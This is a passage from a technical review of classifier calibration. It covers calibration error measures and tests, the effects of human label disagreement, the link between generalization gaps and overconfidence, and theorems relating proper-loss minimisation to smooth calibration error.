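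The measure that gives the stronger guarantee about decisions is hard to estimate. Which measure matters more depends on who uses the predictions. Many users who weigh errors differently would have different thresholds, and few of those thresholds would fall between 0.79 and 0.81, but a single user with a threshold of exactly 0.8 could lose a lot.

The error can also be defined by its effect on decisions. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) describes a measure by Kleinberg and colleagues called the U-calibration error. This is the largest loss, across all decision tasks with bounded payoffs, from following the predictions instead of always taking the best single action. In the spam example, following the filter loses 0.8 units per email compared with deleting everything, so this measure would detect the problem. However, predictions can have a U-calibration error of zero without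 being calibrated.

### Testing for exact calibration

A statistical test checks whether chance alone could explain the observed gaps between confidence and accuracy if the model were perfectly calibrated. It does not measure how large the calibration error is. With 10,000 cases and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.3 percentage points, so a uniform one-point gap would be statistically significant, although it would rarely change a decision. With 100 cases whose confidence is near 0.5, even a ten-point gap is only two standard errors.

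Tests based on the ECE need more data because the ECE ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, reliably detecting an error of 2% required more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. A test that compares average confidence with overall accuracy is more sensitive to a general bias, but it misses overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out.

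Widmann and colleagues built tests that don't require bins. In the binary case, their measure compares pairs of cases. For two independent cases with predictions p and p′ and labels y and y′, they average

(y − p) · k(p, p′) · (y′ − p′)

Each product includes a factor k, which is larger when the two predictions are closer together. If the model is calibrated, the expected average of these products is zero. If it errs in the same direction for similar predictions, the products tend to be positive. Averaging over pairs of different cases in a sample gives an unbiased estimate of the expected average, so the estimate for a calibrated model can easily be negative as well as positive.

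They applied several estimators and tests to pretrained CIFAR-10 classifiers, including ResNets and GoogLeNet, using the 10,000 test images. The estimators ranked the networks differently, and even two versions of the ECE disagreed. The tests gave these results:

| Test of strong calibration | p-values across the networks |
|---|---|
| ECE, compared with simulated labels | All 0 |
| Kernel measure, all pairs of images | All 0 |
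| Kernel measure, 5,000 separate pairs | 0.18 to 0.91 |
| Kernel measure, bounds without assumptions | Mostly 0.99 to 1 |

The ECE test draws labels from the model's probabilities to estimate the ECE that a calibrated model would have by chance. In simulations it rejected calibrated models too often, so its result is weak evidence. The test on all pairs is more trustworthy because it was accurate and powerful in the same simulations. It uses about 50 million pairs, which helps explain why it detected miscalibration when the test on 5,000 pairs did not.

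The best of these tests therefore rejected exact calibration for every network, but a p-value of zero does not show that the errors were large. Widmann and colleagues considered the result consistent with the 2017 finding that modern networks are often miscalibrated. The result supports that finding only in the sense that none of the networks was perfectly calibrated, and many networks that nobody would call overconfident would fail the same test.

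### Disagreement among human labels

All these measures compare predictions with labels, and people often disagree about the right label. Suppose 70% of people would call each comment in a set of online comments toxic, so the majority label is "toxic" for every comment. A model that gives each comment a 1.0 probability of being toxic is calibrated against the majority labels but overconfident by 0.30 against the label of a randomly chosen person. If the model outputs 0.7 instead, it is calibrated against a random person's label and underconfident by 0.30 against the majority label.

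*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on two data sets with many labels per case. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. ChaosNLI has 100 judgements per sentence pair on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers fitted temperatures to the majority labels and to the full spread of human labels, then measured ECE against randomly drawn human labels.

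| Network | Data set | Uncorrected | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | CIFAR-10H | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| ViT | CIFAR-10H | 5.0% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| RoBERTa | ChaosNLI | 27.8% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| DeBERTa | ChaosNLI | 36.0% | 11.6% | 3.5% |

Ordinary temperature scaling helped in all four cases but left the networks too confident about labels on which people disagree. For the ResNet, fitting to the majority labels gave a temperature of 2.0, while fitting to the full human labels gave 3.2. In a small simulation with one ambiguous group of cases, ordinary temperature scaling lowered ECE against the majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised it against the underlying distribution from 6.3% to 9.6%.

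Collecting the right labels may not be expensive. Fitting the temperature to one randomly chosen human label per image worked as well as using all 51, with an ECE of 1.45% for the ResNet. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so random labels give the same expected loss as the full distribution. A single temperature is also easy to fit from noisy labels. Softening the majority labels by the network's average uncertainty gave 1.57% without any extra labels, but this works only if that uncertainty resembles human disagreement.

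*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* used the same two data sets with smaller networks. It compared the two kinds of temperature by their squared error against the human label distribution. Fitting the temperature to human labels lowered the error in all nine configurations, by 0.002 to 0.003 for the three image networks and by 0.045 to 0.134 for the six language configurations.

The larger gaps probably do not come from the type of label alone. The study fitted the majority-label temperature on a separate validation set, but fitted the human-label temperature on half of the multiply labelled test set. ChaosNLI consists of unusually ambiguous examples, so the validation cases may have been easier. In five of the six language configurations, the temperature fitted to human labels also gave the lower ECE against the majority labels, which would be unexpected if only the type of label differed.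 Tao, Luo and colleagues fitted both temperatures on the same cases, so their comparison better isolates the effect of label type.

### How much of the disagreement measurement can explain

Measurement explains very little of the change from overconfidence in 2017 to underconfidence in 2025. The difference between average confidence and accuracy doesn't involve bins, so the choice of bins can't reverse its sign. On a test set of 10,000 images, its standard error is at most about half a percentage point.

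Noise is also too small to account for the large ECEs. With N cases and M bins, chance adds at most about 0.4 · √(M/N) to the expected ECE:

| Result | Reported ECE | Most that chance is likely to add on average |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, ResNet with 110 layers on CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.5 points |
| Guo and colleagues, film reviews with two classes | 6.6% | 3.6 points |
| Minderer and colleagues, BiT with 50 layers after temperature scaling | 1.85% | 2.0 points |

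Roelofs and colleagues warned that bias may have affected the conclusions of the 2017 study. Bias could plausibly have affected its comparisons of recalibration methods, many of which differ by less than a point, but not its main finding. The 9.4% that Hekler and colleagues reported for ConvNeXt is also too large for bias to explain. Even if they had tested it on only a tenth of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, chance would add at most about 2.2 points.

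Error hidden by binning is a greater concern for the findings of good calibration. Minderer and colleagues used 100 equal-count bins, which can hide at most one percentage point of error if accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Their main results generally held when they used other bins, included all the class probabilities or measured each class separately. The ten-bin diagrams of 2005 could hide more error, because on some tasks most predictions fell into the first and last bins.

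The difference between confidence and class probabilities also can't explain why the 2005 and 2017 findings conflict. The selected networks of 2005 were well calibrated on class probabilities, which is the stricter standard, while those of 2017 were poorly calibrated even on confidence.

The choice of measure matters much more for the finer claims. Minderer and colleagues found that ECE rose slightly with model size after temperature scaling, but this rise is about as large as the effects of binning. Many of the differences between recalibration methods are about that size too. ECE estimates are least reliable on small medical data sets. On the breast ultrasound images, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE of more than five percentage points.

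## Calibration on training data and on new data

If measurement cannot explain why the studies disagree, the cause must lie in the networks or their training. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues proposed that the generalization gap explains most of the differences among the findings of 2005, 2017 and 2021. This gap is how much higher a network's error rate is on new data than on its training data.

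They start from an inequality. A researcher can compute ECE on the training set as well as on a test set, and the two values always satisfy

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

This is true of any two non-negative numbers, so it has no empirical content of its own. It is useful because it splits the problem in two: how well calibrated a network is on the cases it learned from, and how much of that carries over to new ones. Carrell and colleagues call the last term the calibration generalization gap. They then make two empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy:

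- Training ECE is close to zero.
- The calibration generalization gap is no larger than the ordinary one, |test error − training error|.

If both are true, test ECE cannot be much larger than the generalization gap. A network that misclassifies 10% of new cases and 8% of its training cases would have a test ECE of at most about two percentage points. If it made no mistakes on its training cases, the limit would be about ten percentage points.

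### Cars against trucks

The main experiments used binary classification of cars and trucks. These experiments required far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so Carrell and colleagues used the car and truck images from CIFAR-5m, a synthetic dataset. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produced the images in CIFAR-5m, and another large network labelled them.

They trained the same small vision transformer in two ways. One copy went through a fixed set of 10,000 images 100 times, while the other saw a million different images once each. Both copies had the same amount of training, so repetition is the obvious explanation for any difference in calibration.

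Early in training, the first copy misclassified more than 20% of the test images but was not too confident overall, with an ECE below 0.05 on both the training and the test images. By about batch 1,000, it gave most of its predictions a confidence of 0.9 or more. Test error was still falling, but test ECE was now rising, the same combination that Guo and colleagues had found. By about batch 4,000, training error and training ECE were approaching zero, and test ECE was close to the test error.

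The copy trained on fresh images had a similar test ECE until about batch 500. After that, its ECE fell to zero on both training and test images. This fits the explanation that Guo and colleagues proposed, since memorizing labels helps a network little if it never trains on the same images again.

Carrell and colleagues also trained eight networks for 100 passes each on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images. The networks' final ECE rose almost linearly with their test error. High test error alone does not explain this, because the network trained on fresh images had an ECE of 0.05 or less over a wide range of test errors. Those values come from successive points in a single training run, but the paper reports similar results for networks measured at the end of training.

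The pattern was much the same across architectures. Carrell and colleagues trained ResNets, DenseNets, AlexNets, plain convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers on fixed sets of 10,000 images. Throughout training, the calibration gap grew roughly in proportion to the generalization gap and stayed below it. A ten-class version with 25,000 images gave the same result. This is evidence against the idea that transformers are inherently better calibrated, though the study did not examine calibration after temperature scaling.

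The evidence is narrow because it comes from a workshop study of small synthetic images, without pretraining or data augmentation. A network supplied the labels, so the experiments leave out human disagreement about ambiguous images. Carrell and colleagues state their claims informally, for "most" supervised settings, and do not specify which settings they mean or how close to zero the training ECE should be.

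### From a gap in accuracy to a gap in calibration

Some simple accounting shows why the two gaps should be related. Suppose a network's average confidence equals its accuracy on the training set. On new data, its overconfidence is then

(training accuracy − test accuracy) − (training confidence − test confidence)

If a network's average confidence matches its accuracy on the training data, its overconfidence on new data is the drop in accuracy minus the drop in confidence. For example, if accuracy falls from 98% on the training data to 90% on new data, and average confidence falls from 98% to 95%, the network is overconfident by five points. Overconfidence can exceed the generalization gap only if the network is more confident about new cases than about training cases, which would be unusual.

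In the extreme case, a binary classifier is certain of every answer and outputs only 0 or 1. Let w be the share of cases that receive a 1, and let a be the fraction of those that are positive. Let b be the fraction of positives among the cases that receive a 0. Then

ECE = w(1 − a) + (1 − w)b

The first term is the share of all cases that the model wrongly classifies as positive, and the second is the share it wrongly classifies as negative. The ECE is their sum, so it equals the error rate.

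A network with a sigmoid output never quite reaches 0 or 1, but the result also holds in the limit. For any binary classifier,

average confidence − accuracy ≤ ECE ≤ average |y − p|

The left side cannot exceed the ECE because it lets positive and negative errors cancel. The ECE cannot exceed the right side because it compares p with the average label of all cases that share that output, and averaging cannot increase the difference. As every prediction approaches 0 or 1, average confidence approaches 1, while |y − p| approaches 1 for wrong predictions and 0 for correct ones. Both sides therefore approach the error rate, as does the ECE between them.

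The same argument applies to the training set. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, so its training ECE goes to zero as its confidence approaches 1. Both of Carrell and colleagues' claims therefore hold almost automatically at the end of such training. Evidence from earlier in training, and from networks that never fit all their labels, is more informative.

Carrell and colleagues say it is easy to see that test ECE converges to test error when a network interpolates and trains forever. This requires the logits to grow without limit on new cases too. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the result for a simpler model, logistic regression with noisy labels and at least as many parameters as training cases. If gradient descent continues indefinitely, cross-entropy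 on new data becomes infinite, and the average squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities stays above a positive constant. If training stops at a well-chosen point, that distance shrinks to zero as the amount of training data grows.

This distance is a stricter measure than ECE, but in this case the ECE cannot go to zero either. The predictions approach 0 and 1, so the ECE approaches the error rate, and noisy labels make some errors unavoidable.

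### Model size relative to the data

In the car and truck experiment, the same network was calibrated or overconfident depending on the data it was trained on. The number of parameters therefore seems to matter mainly relative to the number of training cases and passes over them. A small network trained a hundred times on the same 500 images has far more opportunity to memorize them than a very large network trained only once on each case. The pretraining of language models is closer to the condition in which the network was trained on fresh images.

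This could also explain why ECE sometimes rises and then falls as networks grow, as Alnemari and colleagues found on CIFAR-100. At first, extra parameters reduce training error faster than test error, so the generalization gap widens. Once training error is near zero, any further improvement on new images narrows the gap.

Interpolation isn't necessary for overconfidence, however. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied logistic regression with far more training cases than parameters, on data that really do follow a logistic model. With d parameters and n cases, they prove that for any prediction p above 0.5,

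p − P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) ≈ C · d/n

when d and n are both large and d/n is small. The constant C depends on p but is always positive, so the model is overconfident at every level. Doubling the data halves the error, and doubling the number of parameters doubles it.

The overconfidence arises because the fitted logits are too large and the fitted weights point in slightly the wrong direction. Suppose the inputs are standard normal and the true weights have length 2, while the fitted weights have length 2.2 and point about 18 degrees away from the true direction. Then only about 85% of cases with a predicted probability of 0.9 would be positive.

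In simulations with 100 parameters, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence at every sample size from 400 to 10,000, and it was worse for smaller samples. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and no regularization. But logistic regression was also overconfident on real photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes, with 25,000 training images and 3,072 features per image.

### How well the account fits the image studies

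The account fits the findings of 2005 and 2017 fairly well. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana chose their networks using held-out data, which tends to exclude networks that have memorized their training set. The 110-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 had a test error of 27.8%. If it fitted nearly all its training labels, its generalization gap was almost as large as its test error, and its ECE of 16.5% is within that limit.

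The limit is loose, though. Temperature scaling removed most of this ECE without changing the network's accuracy, so its generalization gap stayed the same. A small gap may be enough for good calibration after ordinary training, but it is not necessary.

The 2021 results are harder to judge. Pinto and colleagues' ViT had almost the same test error as the 152-layer ResNet of 2017 but only about a quarter of its ECE. The account could explain this if the ViT made more mistakes than the ResNet on its training images, but the published comparisons give only test errors. Minderer and colleagues found no consistent effect of pretraining data on BiT's calibration, but they measured it after temperature scaling, so their finding is not conclusive.

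Underconfidence is a clearer failure. Hekler and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.4% for a ConvNeXt that misclassified 13.8% of the test images. This ECE is within the limit if the training error was low enough, but the network was underconfident instead of overconfident. If it had been calibrated on its training set, its average confidence on new images would have had to fall by about nine points more than its accuracy.

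The network was probably already underconfident on its training images. Carrell and colleagues' first claim is about cross-entropy training, and their experiments used ordinary, unsmoothed labels. A binary classifier that perfectly fits labels smoothed with s = 0.1 gives every training case a confidence of 0.95 and is always right. Its training ECE is therefore 5%, and closing the generalization gap would not remove this error.

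### Later experiments

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* that training ECE does not always stay near zero. When they trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, using cross-entropy and several optimizers, training ECE started low, rose and then fell again.

They also prove upper and lower bounds on training ECE for a network that classifies every training case correctly. With two classes, training ECE is between half the average of e^(−m) and the full average, where m is the absolute value of a training case's logit. If every training logit has an absolute value of 5, training ECE is between 0.003 and 0.007.

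Good calibration on the training data doesn't guarantee good calibration on new data. With Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of each update across directions, training ECE fell almost to zero while test ECE remained high. Morosini and colleagues then added two penalties to the loss, one for predictions that change when the image changes slightly and one for margins between the classes that change steeply with the image. In a 20-layer ResNet trained with Muon, these penalties lowered test ECE from 6.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, so most of the improvement probably came from lower confidence.

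On IMDB film reviews, a binary sentiment task, *Certainty-Validity* (2026) reports that the model was much better calibrated after the first training pass than later, though several points less accurate. Accuracy peaked at 87.0% and was still 86.3% four passes later, but over those passes the model made more of its mistakes with certainty. The study uses its own calibration measures, so its results are not directly comparable with ECEs.

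More training data did not steadily improve calibration in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), which fine-tuned a classifier on labels written by a language model. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 points with 5% of the data and 6.6 points with all of it. This is a weak test of the account because the differences were about as large as those between repeated runs. The training procedure also refitted temperatures each time, using only 14 held-back items at the smallest size.

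### Theorems about the calibration gap

Some training methods guarantee similar behaviour on training and new data. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, studied differentially private training, which limits how much any single training case can affect the resulting model. They prove that the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 then differs between training and new data by at most

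(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stricter privacy. They extend the guarantee to calibration. With δ = 0, the limit is 0.05 for ε = 0.1 but 0.46 for ε = 1, so a useful guarantee requires very strict privacy.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bound the calibration gap itself for binary classifiers. With n training cases, n test cases and B bins, the expected gap between training and test ECE is at most

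√(8(I + B ln 2) / n)

The term *I* measures how much information the gap gives about which cases were used for training, so the bound depends on the training method as well as the model. With 20,000 cases and 27 bins, the bound is 0.087 even if *I* is zero, which is too large to show that the calibration gap is as small as one or two percentage points.

They also tested whether training data can be reused for recalibration when this gap is small. In three of four comparisons on binary versions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), reusing the training data gave a smaller gap than recalibrating on 100 held-out cases. The exception was a ResNet trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. Because 100 cases is a small recalibration set, these results do not show that held-out data are unnecessary.

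Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, prove a result closer to Carrell and colleagues' original inequality. For binary classifiers, the smooth calibration error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus a term that grows with the model's complexity and shrinks with the number of training cases, n. They apply this to very wide networks with one hidden layer. More training steps lower the training error term but raise the complexity term, because the weights can move further from their starting values. In one version of the result, balancing the two terms gives a bound proportional to n^(−1/4), so halving the bound requires sixteen times as much data.

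Explicit regularization can also control both terms. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) proves a guarantee for training with a penalty, similar to weight decay, on the model's squared norm. Futami and Nitanda's result for networks instead assumes a margin separates the two classes in the training data, a strong assumption when labels are noisy.

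## What minimising a proper loss guarantees

The true probabilities are calibrated, and they minimize the expected value of any proper loss. This alone does not guarantee that training on a proper loss such as cross-entropy produces a calibrated model. An older version of the scikit-learn guide said that logistic regression "returns well calibrated predictions by default as it directly optimizes log-loss". The current version says only that logistic regression is "more likely" to do so.

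The argument does not account for two problems. The model may be unable to represent the true probabilities, and training minimises the average loss on a sample, not the expected loss. Either problem alone can cause miscalibration.

### A model that cannot represent the truth

Błasiok and colleagues give an example of the first problem with unlimited data. Each case has one measurement, x, and the two classes are equally common. x is uniform between −3 and 1 for negative cases and between −1 and 3 for positive cases. The true probability of the positive class is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1.

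Logistic regression predicts σ(wx + b). By symmetry, the best b is zero, and a numerical calculation gives a best w of about 1.45. The fitted model makes these predictions:

| x | Prediction | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 |

The predictions are too extreme where the classes overlap and not extreme enough elsewhere. The exact ECE is about 0.12, and more data would not reduce it. Setting w to zero would give the constant prediction 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated. But its cross-entropy is 0.693, compared with 0.424 for the fitted model, so minimising the loss produces a miscalibrated model even though a calibrated one was available.

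Logistic regression does guarantee something weaker. At the minimum, the derivatives of the expected loss with respect to b and w are zero, which means that

E[Y − f(X)] = 0 and E[X · (Y − f(X))] = 0

The first equation means that the average prediction equals the share of positives, which is the balance property that scikit-learn mentions for logistic regression without a penalty. Calibration is much more demanding, because the errors must average to zero within every group of cases that receive the same output.

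### When no relabelling helps

The fitted model in this example has the lowest loss in its family, but remapping its outputs would still improve it. Replacing every output below 0.19 with 0, every output above 0.81 with 1 and the rest with 0.5 gives the true probabilities and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.347. Logistic regression cannot produce these outputs because its logit must be a straight line in x.

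Błasiok and colleagues begin with a general version of this observation. For any strictly proper loss, a classifier f is perfectly calibrated exactly when

Risk(f) ≤ Risk(κ(f)) for every relabelling κ

The best relabelling replaces each output p with its observed frequency c(p). If f is calibrated, this changes nothing, so no relabelling can lower the loss. Otherwise the loss falls, because a strictly proper loss is lowest only at c(p).

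Decision trees can meet this condition easily. A tree assigns the same probability to every case that reaches a given leaf, and changing those probabilities produces another tree of the same shape. If training chooses the leaf probabilities to minimize the expected loss, the tree is calibrated, even if it separates the classes poorly.

### A version for approximate calibration

Neural networks can't represent arbitrary relabellings, some of which jump at every point, and nobody expects them to be perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues therefore restrict the relabellings to gradual ones of the form κ(p) = p + η(p), where η(p) and η(p′) differ by no more than |p − p′|. Such a relabelling never reverses the order of two predictions and at most doubles the distance between them. For squared loss, the post-processing gap is the largest improvement that these relabellings can achieve:

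pGap(f) = Risk(f) − min Risk(κ(f)), over gradual relabellings κ

Their main theorem connects this gap to the smooth calibration error, which also uses functions that change gradually with the prediction:

smCE(f)² ≤ pGap(f) ≤ 2 · smCE(f)

If no gradual relabelling lowers the squared loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. By the same bound, if the smooth calibration error is 0.1, some gradual relabelling lowers the loss by at least 0.01.

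The proof needs little more than expanding a square. Changing each prediction from f to f + η(f) changes the expected squared loss by

−2 · E[(Y − f)η(f)] + E[η(f)²]

The expectation in the first term is at most smCE(f), and the second term is never negative, so the loss can fall by at most 2 · smCE(f). For the other inequality, let β be the smooth calibration error and w the weight function that attains it. Choosing η = βw lowers the loss by 2β² − β² · E[w(f)²], which is at least β² because w lies between −1 and 1. If the new prediction falls outside [0, 1], moving it to the nearest endpoint lowers the loss further.

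The spam filter that predicted 0.9 and 0.2, when the true frequencies were 0.7 and 0.2, has a smooth calibration error of 0.10. Its post-processing gap is 0.02, since changing 0.9 to 0.7 is gradual enough to be allowed. The gap lies between the theorem's limits of 0.01 and 0.20. A constant prediction of 0.6, when half the cases are positive, has an error of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, which is exactly the lower limit. The earlier model that gave every positive case 0.51 and every negative case 0.49 has an error of 0.0049 and a gap of 0.0097, just below the upper limit of 0.0098.

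A small post-processing gap guarantees a small smooth calibration error but not a small ECE. The second model has a small gap, yet its ECE is 0.49, and an unrestricted relabelling would reduce its squared loss from 0.24 to zero.

### What changes for cross-entropy

The same definition doesn't work with cross-entropy. Błasiok and colleagues consider a model that predicts ε for half the cases and 1 − ε for the other half, when the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. As ε approaches zero, the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but the cross-entropy grows without limit because the model gives almost no probability to the true class in one case in ten. Relabelling can therefore reduce the cross-entropy by an unlimited amount even though the smooth calibration error stays small.

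They solve this by relabelling logits instead of probabilities. A logit z becomes z + η(z), where η is again gradual and never moves a logit by more than 4. The matching calibration error uses weight functions of the logit that lie between −1 and 1 and change by at most a quarter of the change in the logit, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. If pGap* and smCE* are the new gap and error, then

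2 · smCE*(f)² ≤ pGap*(f) ≤ 4 · smCE*(f)

The ordinary smooth calibration error is never larger than smCE*, so a small gap guarantees that both are small. If no allowed change to the logits lowers the cross-entropy by more than 0.0002, both errors are at most 0.01.

Temperature scaling with a temperature of at least 0.5 is an allowed change, except for logits so large that it would move them by more than 4. When temperature scaling substantially lowers a binary network's test cross-entropy, this is direct evidence that the network does not meet the condition.

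Some proper losses change abruptly when a prediction crosses a threshold. To handle these, *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) adds a little random noise to the predictions. For a broad class of proper losses, it then bounds how much relabelling can reduce the loss when the smooth calibration error is small, and proves that this bound is tight up to a constant factor.

The extension to language models by Nakkiran and colleagues also has an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if the corresponding changes to its outputs could reduce its loss only slightly.

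### Why deep networks might meet the condition

The theorem shows that a network's calibration error is small exactly when its gap is small, meaning that no simple relabelling would lower its loss by much. It doesn't explain why a trained network would meet that condition. Błasiok and colleagues suggest three explanations, but only the second has a proof, which applies to an idealized kind of training.

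The first is that a developer whose network has a large post-processing gap could lower its test loss by adding a few layers and training again, because those layers can compute a gradual relabelling. A developer who keeps making such improvements until none are left should end up with a small gap. The argument is heuristic because it assumes that training finds the best use of the new layers and that the developer wants to lower the test loss, not just the error rate.

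The second answer concerns structural risk minimization, which chooses the model that minimizes

Risk(f) + λ · μ(f)

where μ(f) measures the model's complexity, for instance by its depth, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Błasiok and colleagues assume that applying a gradual relabelling to any model in the family gives another model in the family, and that this raises μ by at most 1. They prove that the minimizer then has a post-processing gap of at most λ under squared loss, and hence a smooth calibration error of at most √λ. The proof takes one line. The minimizer scores no worse than its relabelled version, whose penalty is larger by at most λ, so relabelling cannot lower the risk by more than λ. With λ = 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01.

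This result would apply to ordinary networks if stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, in effect minimised such a penalised loss. Many researchers suspect that it does something similar, but nobody has identified the penalty, so applying the theorem to real networks is still conjecture.

The third answer is a conjecture about stochastic gradient descent. In a deep enough network, relabelling the output may require only a simple change to the parameters. If that change would lower the loss, training should already have found it. Błasiok and colleagues call this informal and speculative. Nakkiran and colleagues, who rely on a similar assumption for language models, cite a theorem that partly supports it. Roughly, if a model has the lowest loss in a family of networks, no change computed by a somewhat smaller network can improve it. The theorem assumes that training finds the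 minimum, so it shows what larger networks can represent but not what gradient descent learns.

All three answers depend on depth. A deep network, unlike logistic regression, can apply a curved function to its own logit. In the example with overlapping classes, even a small network could learn a logit that stays near zero between −1 and 1 and becomes large outside that range.

### The conflicting studies

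Błasiok and colleagues reconcile the 2017 and 2021 image studies by distinguishing training loss from test loss. Because training minimizes the training loss, they expect both generations of networks to be close to optimal under relabelling on the training set. To be well calibrated on new cases, a network must also be close to optimal under relabelling on the test set. The 2017 networks fitted small data sets completely, so lowering the training loss was very different from lowering the test loss. Later models learned from much larger data sets, where the two losses stay closer together.

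The success of temperature scaling supports this account of the 2017 networks. This simple relabelling produced a large gain on new images, but it would have raised the loss on training images that a network already classified correctly.

This explanation is less certain for the 2021 models, because the amount of pretraining data made little difference to BiT's calibration after temperature scaling, and most of the models finished training on the much smaller ImageNet. It fits language model pretraining better.

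Błasiok and colleagues say that any theory must account for the well-calibrated small networks of 2005, but they do not analyse them separately. Those networks were selected on held-out data, which would fit the theorem because such selection tends to exclude any network that a simple relabelling would improve much.

The underconfident classifiers of 2025 don't contradict the theorem either. If label smoothing caused the underconfidence, training minimised a loss that is not lowest when the network predicts the true probabilities. A network can reach the minimum of that loss and still have a large post-processing gap under ordinary cross-entropy.

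### From the whole population to a training sample

The theorem about structural risk minimization concerns the expected loss over the whole population, which nobody can minimize directly. Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider treating the population loss as if it could be minimized a reasonable simplification when data are plentiful, as when a language model sees each text only once. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, object that the theorem therefore doesn't cover practical training, and that its complexity penalty is too abstract to correspond to standard methods.

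They replace the expected squared loss with its average over n training cases and the abstract penalty with λ times the squared norm of the model. If gradual relabellings never lead outside the model family, the smooth calibration error on the training set is at most

√(λ + e)

where e is how far training stopped above the lowest possible value of the penalized loss. On new data, the bound has two further terms. One grows with the flexibility of the family, and the other shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

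The condition on the family is hard to satisfy. Fujisawa and Futami studied kernel methods, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities to the training cases. The condition holds for the Laplace kernel, in which similarity decays exponentially with distance, when there is only one input variable. It fails for the Laplace kernel with two or more input variables, and for the popular Gaussian kernel with any number. For the cases where it fails, they prove a weaker guarantee, with a bound that shrinks like n^(−1/4) for a fixed λ.

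Even the stronger guarantee requires a very large sample. If training reaches the minimum, the two main terms of one version of the bound for the one-input Laplace kernel are √λ and 30/√(nλ). With the best choice of λ, their sum falls to 0.1 only when n reaches about 144 million. So penalized training can control calibration in principle, but this guarantee can't explain good calibration at ordinary sample sizes.

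The models did much better in experiments than the bound suggests. On simulated data with one input, the error of kernel regression with squared loss was lowest at an intermediate penalty λ. With logistic loss, the error was high at some intermediate values of λ but approached zero when λ was very large, because the model then predicted the base rate for every case. The one-input theory also applies to recalibration, where the only input is the output of an existing model. When Fujisawa and Futami recalibrated small networks in this way on two image data sets, the error fell as they used more cases for recalibration.

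Futami and Nitanda raise the same objection about the population and the sample, and avoid it by bounding the training error for particular algorithms. For a type of gradient boosting that adds one decision tree at a time, they prove that after T rounds, the lowest smooth calibration error reached on the training set is at most a constant divided by T + 2. Unlike their result for networks, this does not require a margin between the classes. But each tree must be at least as deep as the number of features, and the bound for new data includes a term proportional to √(2^m / n) for trees of depth m and n training cases. With 20 features, 2^m is at least about a million, so the guarantee requires far more than a million cases. They note that shallow trees are often well calibrated in practice, which their theorem does not explain.

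### Overconfidence when the model is correct

Bai and colleagues' theorem on logistic regression without a penalty isolates the effect of limited data. In their setting, the features are independent and normally distributed, and the label is positive with probability σ(w* · x) for some true weights w*. Logistic regression can represent these probabilities exactly, and w* minimizes the expected loss, so any systematic overconfidence must come from minimizing the loss on a finite sample.

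With d features and n training cases, the overconfidence is about C · d/n, where C depends on the prediction and the length of the true weights. When that length is 1, as in the published simulations, C is about 0.7 for a prediction of 0.6, 1.5 for 0.8 and 1.3 for 0.9. With 100 features and 10,000 cases, a prediction of 0.8 is about 1.5 percentage points too high. With 2,000 cases, the formula gives between seven and eight points, though it becomes less accurate as d/n grows.

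Bai and colleagues derive this from an exact formula for the true frequency behind a prediction. Let ŵ be the fitted weights, θ the angle between them and w*, and Z a standard normal variable. Then

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = E[σ( (‖w*‖ / ‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · z + ‖w*‖ · sin θ · Z )]

where z is the logit of p. Fitted weights that are too long or point in the wrong direction make the first term smaller than z. The second term represents the part of the true logit that the model missed. It averages to zero, but it still lowers the frequency when z is positive, because the sigmoid flattens as the logit rises and an upward error therefore adds less probability than an equal downward error removes.

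Fitting a temperature on the training cases could not correct this overconfidence. Multiplying all the weights by the same number gives another logistic regression, so the fitted model already has the best scale for those cases. A temperature above 1 helps only on new data. A model can therefore be optimal under a relabelling on the training set and still be overconfident on new data, even if it is simple and has far fewer parameters than cases.

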